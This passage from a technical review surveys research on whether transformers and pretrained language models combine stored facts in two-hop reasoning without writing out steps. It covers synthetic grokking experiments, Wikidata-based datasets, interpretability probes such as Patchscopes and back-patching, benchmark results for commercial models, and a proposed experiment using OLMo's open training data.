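Training on every token doesn't always prevent this kind of generalization. Yao and colleagues trained GPT-2 networks this way, and the networks reached 100% accuracy on held-out questions. Word order may explain the difference. Their questions put the relations first, so the network never has to predict a relation at the point where it looks up the people.

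### Splitting the gradient

An obvious suspect for the decline is memorization of the training set's accidental word frequencies. Zhang and Chen could test this because they generated the data and knew every probability exactly. For the scores the network gives to the possible next words, the gradient of the loss is *q* − *e*, where *q* is the network's prediction and *e* is 1 for the word that occurs and 0 for all others. They split it into three terms:

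*q* − *e* = (*q* − *p*ref) + (*p*ref − *p*train) + (*p*train − *e*)

Here *p*train gives the frequencies in the training set, and *p*ref is the output of a predictor that treats all entities alike. The first term moves the network towards *p*ref, and the second moves it from there towards the accidental frequencies in the training set. The third is sampling noise, which depends on the sentence the network is reading.

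Suppose the network gives each of Michelle's relations a probability of 0.1, and the current sentence continues with "birth-year".

| Term | Birth-year | University |
|---|---|---|
| Towards *p*ref | 0.1 − 0.1 = 0 | 0.1 − 0.1 = 0 |
| Towards the training frequencies | 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.4 | 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.4 |
| Sampling noise | 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 | 0.5 − 0 = 0.5 |
| Total | −0.9 | 0.1 |

A negative value raises a word's score. Once the network has learned the frequencies and predicts 0.5 for each word, the first two terms cancel. The noise remains and changes sign whenever the other sentence comes up, so it disturbs the network throughout training.

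To remove a term, Zhang and Chen replaced the observed word at the three open points with a probability distribution. Using *p*train as the target removes the noise, and using *p*ref also removes the second term. They ran each version of Baton-Q₀ six times, with learned position vectors and with rotary positions. The table gives peak and final OOD accuracy.

| Target at the open points | Learned positions | Rotary positions |
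|---|---|---|
| Observed word | 78%, then 49% | 69%, then 35% |
| *p*train | 93%, then 73% | 83%, then 63% |
| *p*ref | 93%, then 58% | 89%, then 32% |
| None (answer-only loss) | 99%, then 99% | 99%, then 82% |

With learned positions, removing the noise alone raises peak accuracy from 78% to 93%. When the pull towards accidental frequencies is also removed, the peak doesn't rise further, and final accuracy is lower on average. Accuracy declines in every version that has targets at these points, so neither noise nor memorized frequencies fully explains the decline.

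With rotary positions, accuracy also declines in four of the six runs that use the answer-only loss. The next-token loss therefore worsens the decline in rotary models but isn't its only cause.

### Where the answers are lost

During the decline, the network still answers every individual fact about the people in the OOD questions and still finds the bridge. At the end of training, the state that passes on the bridge predicted it correctly for 86–100% of OOD questions in 17 of 18 runs, and for 78% in the other. Manually inserting the correct bridge's embedding raised accuracy by at most 18 percentage points.

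The loss therefore occurs mainly in the second step, at the position that produces the answer. Zhang and Chen read the prediction there just before the network's final feed-forward sublayer, the part of a layer that transforms each position separately. With *p*ref as the target, accuracy there fell from 84% to 53% over the last 1,000 epochs, almost in parallel with the accuracy of the final output. The final feed-forward sublayer also turned some correct OOD answers into wrong ones, but never did so for ID questions.

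They also traced the decline to one target, the one after "Barack 's wife 's", where the network has to predict one of Michelle's relations. When they removed only this target from the *p*ref version, final accuracy stayed at 99–100% in all six runs. Adding it to answer-only training lowered final accuracy to 37% on average. The other targets kept their weight in these experiments, so the decline doesn't come from the answer having less weight when the network trains on many words.

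With ordinary targets, removing this word raised peak accuracy to 96%, but final accuracy was only 61%, so the remaining words also contribute to the drop. Doubling the number of two-hop sentences didn't help, nor did changing a single optimizer setting late in training.

Baton-Q₀'s design avoids both missing storage and an unreadable bridge, so neither can easily explain this failure. No two-hop sentence trains the second step for people in the OOD graph, so that step may be free to change for them, though Zhang and Chen consider the mechanism an open question.

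Their networks have about 3.4 million parameters and are trained on a single sentence template for 3,000 passes through the data. In natural text, many more words can follow "Barack's wife", including verbs that name no relation. A relation often does follow, so the conflicting target is realistic, although its strength is not. The failure on uncombined facts, at least, doesn't depend on the template. Karmim and colleagues found it in English biographies with both a Llama-style network and GPT-2.

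### Real facts rarely form enough chains

With real facts, a researcher can't choose φ freely. *Grokking in the Wild* (Abramov, Steinbauer and Kasneci, 2025) uses 2WikiMultiHopQA, a public set of questions that require combining facts from Wikipedia. The dataset's φ is only about 0.5, or one inferred fact for every two atomic facts. An eight-layer GPT-2 network trained on the original comparison questions fitted them perfectly but showed no later jump in accuracy on new ones.

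Writing more questions about the same facts can raise φ only up to a limit. For two-hop questions, the limit is about *b*, the average number of facts per entity. Abramov and colleagues derive a general limit of *b*ⁿ⁻¹ for chains of *n* facts in a random graph. To get past this limit, they had a language model generate new facts along with new questions.

| Task | Atomic facts | Inferred facts | φ after expansion |
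|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | 120 → 1,000 | 60 → 8,000 | 8 |
| Composition (chaining) | 200 → 800 | 100 → 5,000 | 6.25 |

For comparison questions, the language model invented more places and paired them in questions such as whether a site in Avignon and the Louvre are in the same country. For composition questions, it turned the text into a graph, added links, and wrote questions about paths of two or three facts. The researchers aimed for ratios above 3.6. They treat that figure as a minimum, although Wang and colleagues' experiments don't establish a minimum.

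Training ran for up to about 300,000 steps, and the reported results are the best of three runs. At 512 examples per step, one pass through the 9,000 comparison examples takes about 18 steps, so a full run makes roughly 17,000 passes. Although the facts are real, the amount of repetition is as artificial as in the symbolic experiments.

The table shows the results for facts written as short triples. It gives one score per task for GPT-4o and o1-mini, two OpenAI models from 2024, because nobody outside the company knows which facts the models had already combined in training.

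| Model | Comparison, ID | Comparison, OOD | Composition, ID | Composition, OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, original data | 70% | 59% | not reported | 3% |
| GPT-2, expanded data | 100% | 96% | 93% | 7% |
| GPT-4o | 87% (one score) | | 25% (one score) | |
| o1-mini | 88% (one score) | | 32% (one score) | |

The paper's abstract reports 95–100% accuracy on 2WikiMultiHopQA, but on OOD questions only the comparison task reaches that range. Averaged over both tasks, the small network's OOD accuracy is 52%, below GPT-4o's 56% and o1-mini's 60%. Wang and colleagues found the same contrast between comparing and chaining with invented facts. Their splits differ, however, because Abramov and colleagues define OOD questions by new combinations of entities and relations.

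When the network had to learn from full Wikipedia-style paragraphs instead of triples, it learned more slowly and gained little on OOD comparisons.

#### Could shortcuts produce these scores?

The network may well use shortcuts to answer comparison questions. The example question has a yes-or-no answer, so with balanced classes a guess is right half the time. The names also contain clues. If the network has learned that several places with "Paris" in their names are in France, it can classify "Paris Louvre Museum" without having stored a fact about the Louvre. The original facts concern places in only five countries, which makes such associations easy to learn. The researchers balanced the classes and tracked φ, but their procedure for generating questions includes no step to remove these clues.

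The 96% score therefore shows that the network learned to compare places, but not how often it did so by combining two separately stored facts. This uncertainty matters less for composition on OOD questions, where the score was low, so any shortcuts didn't help the network much. The 93% score on ID composition questions is weaker evidence that the network combined facts, since real answers such as nationalities are often predictable from the subject or the relation.

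#### Do the added facts have to be true?

*Grokking in the Wild* reports that even factually wrong synthetic data can strengthen reasoning. It attributes this to the data forcing the network to rely on how facts connect instead of memorizing them. This is plausible for a network trained from scratch, because it has no earlier knowledge for a false statement to contradict. If the added facts are consistent with each other, they work like the invented facts in the standard dataset, which aren't true either.

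A false fact about an entity in the test, however, competes with the correct answer. The researchers warn that false additions could distort real knowledge and leave measuring this to future work. A direct experiment would compare true and false additions at the same φ, with and without overlap between the added entities and those in the test.

### A dense part of Wikidata

Zhang and colleagues avoided generated facts by looking for a part of the real graph with enough chains. They searched Wikidata5M, a large collection of facts from Wikidata, for people who are both the object and the subject of many facts. With in(*e*) facts leading to a person *e* and out(*e*) facts leading away, they ranked people by

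score(*e*) = in(*e*) · out(*e*) / (in(*e*) + out(*e*))

Someone with 50 facts in each direction scores 25, while someone with 99 in one direction and one in the other scores about 1. The dataset consists of the 100 highest-ranked people, everything directly linked to them, and all facts among these entities. It has 14,995 entities, 176 relations and 16,184 atomic facts, 95% of them ID. Sampling 110,700 two-hop questions for training reduced φ from 9.60 to 7.2.

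They trained looped networks with two passes on these facts and, for comparison, on the standard invented ones.

| Network and facts | II | OI | IO | OO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, invented | 100% | 97% | 97% | 84% |
| GPT-2, Wikidata | 100% | 98% | 79% | 66% |
| Llama-style, invented | 100% | 99% | 83% | 54% |
| Llama-style, Wikidata | 99% | 98% | 74% | 62% |

Looped networks can answer many questions about real facts that were never combined in training. The remaining errors occur mostly when the second fact is out-of-distribution (OOD), as they did with invented facts.

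#### An unusual graph

The graph is far from random. It has only about 1.1 facts per entity, so φ would be about 1.1 in the random-graph limit, but the actual φ is almost nine times as high. The number of chains through an entity is in(*e*) · out(*e*), so a few people with many incoming and outgoing facts can produce most of the chains.

By these counts, the great majority of entities have only one fact, which links them to one of the 100 central people. The central people therefore serve as bridges very often in training. If all chains ran through them, each would be the bridge in about 1,100 training questions, compared with about 137 per entity in the standard dataset. In the two-graph design, by contrast, OOD entities never serve as bridges in training. This difference may be one reason plain looping succeeds here.

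Second, the first relation is often redundant. If the graph's only fact about a person is who their father was, the network can go from the person to the father without using the relation "father". In the standard dataset, every entity has 20 relations, so the network has to use the one given in the question.

#### How far the filter reaches

Zhang and colleagues removed chains that return to their starting point. To limit guessing from the relations alone, they also required each pair of relations to have at least ten different answers, with no answer correct for more than 20% of that pair's questions. A network that uses only the relations can therefore answer at most about 20% of questions correctly, well below the 62–66% on OO questions.

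The filter doesn't stop a network from guessing the answer from the subject. For example, people often have the same citizenship as their father. Real relations also overlap in ways that random ones don't. If a person's "father" fact is OOD, training may still use the reverse "child" fact.

The Llama-style network did better on OO questions about real facts than on those about invented facts (62% against 54%). Shortcuts could explain this, as could its extra training on the central people.

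The published results for the Wikidata graph don't include a standard transformer, which would have been the most useful control. If OO questions really require a network to combine facts that were never combined in training, a standard transformer should score close to zero on them. A score well above zero would roughly measure how much the shortcuts contribute to the looped networks' 62–66%.

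## Whether the findings hold in pretrained language models

Pretrained language models learn from natural text, where a fact appears in many wordings and nobody controls which facts appear together. If they work like the standard transformers in the synthetic studies, they should find the bridge more reliably than they use it, do better when two lookups can run in parallel than when one depends on the other, and be unable to use a newly taught fact as a second step. The evidence supports the first two predictions fairly well but partly contradicts the third.

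### A weak second step

*Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues, 2024) found substantial evidence that pretrained models perform the first reasoning step internally, but only moderate evidence for the second. Larger models showed clearer signs of the first step but not of the second.

In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) studied six models with 6.9 to 70 billion parameters, using prompts such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". They used Patchscopes, a method that inserts a hidden state into a different prompt and checks what the model generates. John Lennon, the bridge, usually became readable in early layers at the word "Imagine". Yoko Ono, the answer, became readable in later layers, at the last word.

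Biran and colleagues suspected that models fail when they find the bridge too late, because the remaining layers no longer hold the second fact. They tested this with *back-patching*, which moves a hidden state from a later layer back to an earlier one and continues the computation from there, so the model uses its earlier layers again, much as a looped transformer does. Among questions that a model had answered incorrectly even though it could recall both facts, at least one such move produced the correct answer in up to 66% of cases.

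This supports the storage view, but 66% is an upper limit. A 32-layer model has almost 500 pairs of a later and an earlier layer, and back-patching counts as successful if any one pair works, so some successes may be luck. Late bridges also don't explain every failure. In LLaMA 3 8B, the bridge first appeared at layer 11.9 on average for wrong answers and 8.9 for correct ones, but in LLaMA 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B it appeared slightly earlier for wrong answers. Where back-patching worked, the earlier layers could use a state that later layers had produced, so those failures can't have been entirely due to the state being in a form the earlier layers couldn't read.

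### How well recent models answer without written steps

Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, tested commercial models on questions such as who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year 1900 plus the atomic number of rubidium. The models had to answer immediately.

| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
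| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

All models were at or near chance on four-hop questions. Memorized answers are unlikely to explain the higher scores, because few texts would connect rubidium with a Nobel laureate. Greenblatt also designed the questions so that a model that always gave the most common answer would be right less than 5% of the time.

Gemini's score is less certain because its reasoning can't be switched off. Greenblatt counted every response that contained reasoning as wrong, but still estimates a slightly under 10% chance that hidden reasoning significantly inflated the score. Developers have since released stronger models, but newer models don't always do better at this task. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, did worse than Opus 4.

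The table's scores for Opus 4 and Gemini come from prompts with *filler tokens*, here the numbers from 1 to 300, after the question. Without them, Gemini scored 46% on two-hop and 18% on three-hop questions, and Opus 4 scored 17% and 5%. Filler gives a model more positions at which to compute but no more layers, so unlike looping, it doesn't let the model return to its lower layers.

Greenblatt's other tests show the same contrast that Wang and colleagues found between comparing and chaining. In one test, the model had to add two numerical facts, such as Rosalind Franklin's age at death and the number of crusades, which it can look up at the same time. In another, it had to name the chemical element whose atomic number equals such a sum, which adds a lookup that can't start until the model has the sum.

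| Model | Sum of two facts | Element with that atomic number |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 85.7% | 7.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 89.0% | 36.0% |

The two tests draw on nearly the same facts, and the models know the elements well, so missing knowledge can't explain the drop. These much larger models also seem to have particular difficulty with dependent lookups.

In *ImplicitHop*, Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) tested open models in October 2026 on chains of facts from Wikidata, with reasoning switched off. They used a chain only if the model could answer a separate question about each fact in it. DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron answered 37–64% of two-hop questions correctly from memory, but at most 12% of those with four or more hops.

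All three models answered every two-hop question correctly when the prompt stated the facts, with invented names and 16 decoy chains. They can therefore chain two facts, but they have difficulty when the facts are stored in their weights. This fits the storage view, because a model can read a fact from the prompt without having a copy of it in its upper layers.

To limit shortcuts, Detkov and colleagues dropped chains in which Wikidata directly links two entities that are not neighbours in the chain. But training documents may still mention such entities together, so the 37–64% may include some memorized answers. Yang and colleagues guarded more strictly against these joint mentions in their shortcut-free test.

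### Teaching a pretrained model new facts

Fine-tuning on invented facts gives better control over what a model has seen. Balesni and colleagues taught four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, 693 pairs of invented facts. Each pair stated whom a person married and where the spouse was born. For 450 pairs, training also included the two-hop question of where the person's spouse was born. All four models performed at chance on this question for the other 243 pairs, although they recalled the single facts and did much better when they wrote out the spouse's name.

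All four explanations predict this failure. The test questions are OO questions. Training contained 450 two-hop facts for 900 ID facts, so φ was only 0.5. Each invented spouse was the bridge in a single chain, so training put little pressure on the models to combine facts instead of memorizing answers. An additional loss that rewarded Llama for representing the bridge at layer 10 didn't help. The model learned to represent the bridge there for the training questions but not for new ones.

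The models did better when only one of the facts was new. Balesni and colleagues taught Llama 3 8B facts such as an invented person's favourite programming language, then asked who had created that language. The model recalled over 99% of the new facts and about 65% of the real facts about who created each language, but answered only about 20% of the two-hop questions correctly. If it looked up the two facts independently and always used the first answer in the second lookup, it would get about 0.99 × 0.65 ≈ 64% right, so it loses most of those correct answers when it combines the facts.

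In *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) tested OLMo-7b, a 7-billion-parameter model, with a new fact in each position. They measured how high the correct answer ranked among the possible answers. The table matches these experiments to the synthetic question types, on the assumption that the model had already used the known facts in combination during pretraining.

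| New fact | Example question | Synthetic type | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | the birthplace of Russ's spouse | OO | chance |
| First only | the language spoken in John Doe's city | OI | about 20% correct in Balesni and colleagues' tests; better rank in OLMo |
| Second only | the mayor of the city with the Sensoji temple | IO | better rank in OLMo |

The last row conflicts with the synthetic studies, where standard transformers almost never answer IO questions. OLMo learned that John Doe was the mayor of Tokyo only from direct statements, yet this raised his rank among possible answers to a question that didn't name Tokyo. A higher rank is weaker evidence than a correct answer, and the effect appeared only at certain learning rates. Still, it suggests that a model can use a new fact in the second step even if the fact was never used that way in training.

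Feng and colleagues then trained only some of the layers. Training the early layers helped only when the new fact was the first step, and training the late layers helped only when it was the second. This is some of the clearest support for the storage view in a pretrained model. Ordinary fine-tuning stored the facts in both early and late layers.

That may also explain why direct statements were enough. Fine-tuning changes weights throughout the model, so it can leave a copy in the upper layers even if the model could fit the training examples without one. The synthetic networks train for more than a thousand passes with weight decay, which may remove such a copy. No published experiment seems to have tested this explanation.

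The order of training also matters. Feng and colleagues propose that a model learns to draw conclusions from new facts by training on conclusions that follow from facts it has already learned. As this proposal predicts, models failed to generalize when all the facts came after the conclusions that follow from them in continued pretraining. The standard synthetic experiments don't test the effect of order because they mix facts and conclusions throughout training.

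A model may recall a fact but be unable to use it. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) tests, for example, whether a model that has learned to associate Paris with "crab" extends the association to Munich. Success was more closely related to how well a linear map could read the underlying facts before fine-tuning than to how well the model recalled them, even after controlling for how often the subjects occurred. The task involves statistical inference rather than a two-hop question, but the result suggests that checking each fact separately, as Detkov and colleagues did, can miss differences that affect whether a model can combine them.

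### Correct answers without a visible bridge

Some results suggest that pretrained models often don't find the bridge before the answer. *Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) applied Patchscopes to two- to four-hop questions that GPT-J and Llama 3 8B had answered correctly. The table shows the average layer at which each entity first became readable, before any filtering of noisy outputs.

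| Hops | GPT-J: first bridge | GPT-J: answer | Llama 3: first bridge | Llama 3: answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.4 | 8.4 | 4.6 | 10.1 |
| 3 | 3.6 | 5.1 | 4.1 | 4.6 |
| 4 | 5.4 | 9.5 | 5.6 | 4.2 |

Liu and colleagues looked for the first bridge at the subject and the answer at the last word. When Llama is given four-hop questions, the answer appears in an earlier layer than the first bridge, a pattern they call *layer-order inversion*. If the model worked out each step in turn, the answer should appear last. They conclude that the model recalls likely answers from the whole context in its early layers and selects among them later.

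The finding is consistent with the two-step circuit for two-hop questions, where the answer came clearly after the bridge in both models. In GPT-J, the answer also came later on average for longer questions. A readable answer may not contribute to the output. Liu and colleagues found that damaging early states at the last words hurt GPT-J's answers more than damaging the subject did, but hurt Llama's much less.

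Shortcuts could explain why the answer appears so early in longer questions. By Liu and colleagues' counts, when Llama 3 8B knew all the facts, it correctly answered 59% of two-hop questions, 41% of three-hop questions and 41% of four-hop questions. The newer models that Detkov and colleagues tested correctly answered at most 12% of four-hop questions after filtering. The prompts and scoring differ, but a gap this large suggests that many of the four-hop answers in Liu and colleagues' test were easy to guess.

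Lin and colleagues looked in pretrained models for the direct link from subject to answer that they had found in small networks trained with identity examples. They fine-tuned the models on single facts and then gave them incomplete questions, such as in which city a novel "was born", without mentioning its author. Fine-tuning made the author's birthplace a more likely response when the model answered the full two-hop question correctly, but only slightly more likely when it still got that question wrong.

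This is consistent with a direct link, but a model could also guess that "born" refers to the author and then look up the author's birthplace in two steps. Biran and colleagues had removed questions that a model could answer without the subject or without the first relation (10–14% of their questions, depending on the model), so direct links can't account for all the two-step traces they found.

Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, found evidence of both routes in Llama 3 3B. When the model translated a word's antonym into Spanish, the logit lens showed the bridge, the English antonym, before the Spanish word. When the model correctly gave the birth year of a film's director, the director usually didn't appear in the logit lens. The bridge was less visible in tasks where a single fixed shift could turn the input's embedding into the answer's (*r*²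 = 0.65). Its visibility was only weakly related to accuracy (*r*² = 0.22), so the direct route isn't necessarily less reliable on familiar tasks.

### Which differences from the synthetic experiments matter

Varied wording, the most obvious difference, isn't enough to make a model combine two new facts. Balesni and colleagues trained on 30 phrasings of each question, and their models still performed at chance. The varied biographies that Karmim and colleagues used didn't help either.

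Long documents may matter more. When Balesni and colleagues put both new facts in the same training document, Llama 3 8B performed above chance on two-hop questions. In such a document, a person's name helps predict the spouse's birthplace later in the text, so the model can learn a direct link between the name and the birthplace. Two-hop statements therefore aren't always necessary, but the result doesn't show that the model combined separately stored facts. Karmim and colleagues leave open whether related facts in long natural documents can replace explicit two-hop statements.

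Size also seems to matter more than in the synthetic studies. Khandelwal and Pavlick measured how often models failed a combined question despite answering both parts correctly. This failure rate fell from 72% to 39% between the 1-billion and 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3, and from 74% to 49% between the 1-billion and 32-billion versions of OLMo 2. But it didn't improve between Llama's 70-billion and 405-billion versions. Larger models may also have memorized more complete two-hop statements, which would lower the rate even if they were no better at combining facts.

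A later part of *Physics of Language Models*, from November 2026, shows that even a simple chain can require a lot of training. The prompt stated three birth years and three pairs of people born in the same year, then asked for the birth year of someone whose year had to be inferred. Transformers with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, answered only about 50% of the questions correctly, while guessing would get 33.3%. Most of this advantage disappeared when the prompt included 500 tokens of unrelated text. Failure to store the facts can't explain these errors, because the prompt contained every fact. Smaller pretrained models may therefore fail at two-hop questions partly because they haven't yet learned to follow a chain.

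### A test with open training data

The frontier results can't show whether a fact must have served as a second step, because nobody outside the companies knows how often training used it that way. The OLMo models allow such a test, since their developers publish the training data. It could work as follows:

1. Choose facts that the model recalls reliably in several wordings, such as Michelle's birth year.
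2. Search the training text for statements that use each fact as a second step without naming the bridge, such as "Malia's mother was born in 1964". Count these separately from direct statements of the fact.
3. Ask two-hop questions that reach the same fact by a different route. Keep only questions whose subject and answer never occur in the same training document.
4. Compare facts that have equally many direct statements but different numbers of second-step uses.

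If the exposure view holds, accuracy should be near zero for facts with no second-step uses and rise with the number of such uses. If accuracy depends only on how often a fact is stated directly, the requirement for second-step uses doesn't carry over to natural text. The comparison would be imperfect, because a text search will miss some wordings and well-known people tend to have more statements of every kind written about them.

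An experiment with invented people would avoid both problems. Researchers could continue pretraining an OLMo model on three groups of facts, with the same number of direct statements for each fact:

| Added text | What success on new two-hop questions would show |
|---|---|
| None | Direct statements are enough |
| Statements that use the fact as a second step for other people | Second-step exposure helps |
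| Long documents that also contain facts leading to the same bridge | Related facts in one document can replace two-hop statements |

The direct statements should come first, because Feng and colleagues found that order matters. Each test question should start from a person whom no training document mentions together with the answer, so that the model can't rely on a direct link between the two. If the model could use only the facts with second-step statements in new questions, the requirement that Ye and colleagues found in small networks would also hold in a pretrained language model.
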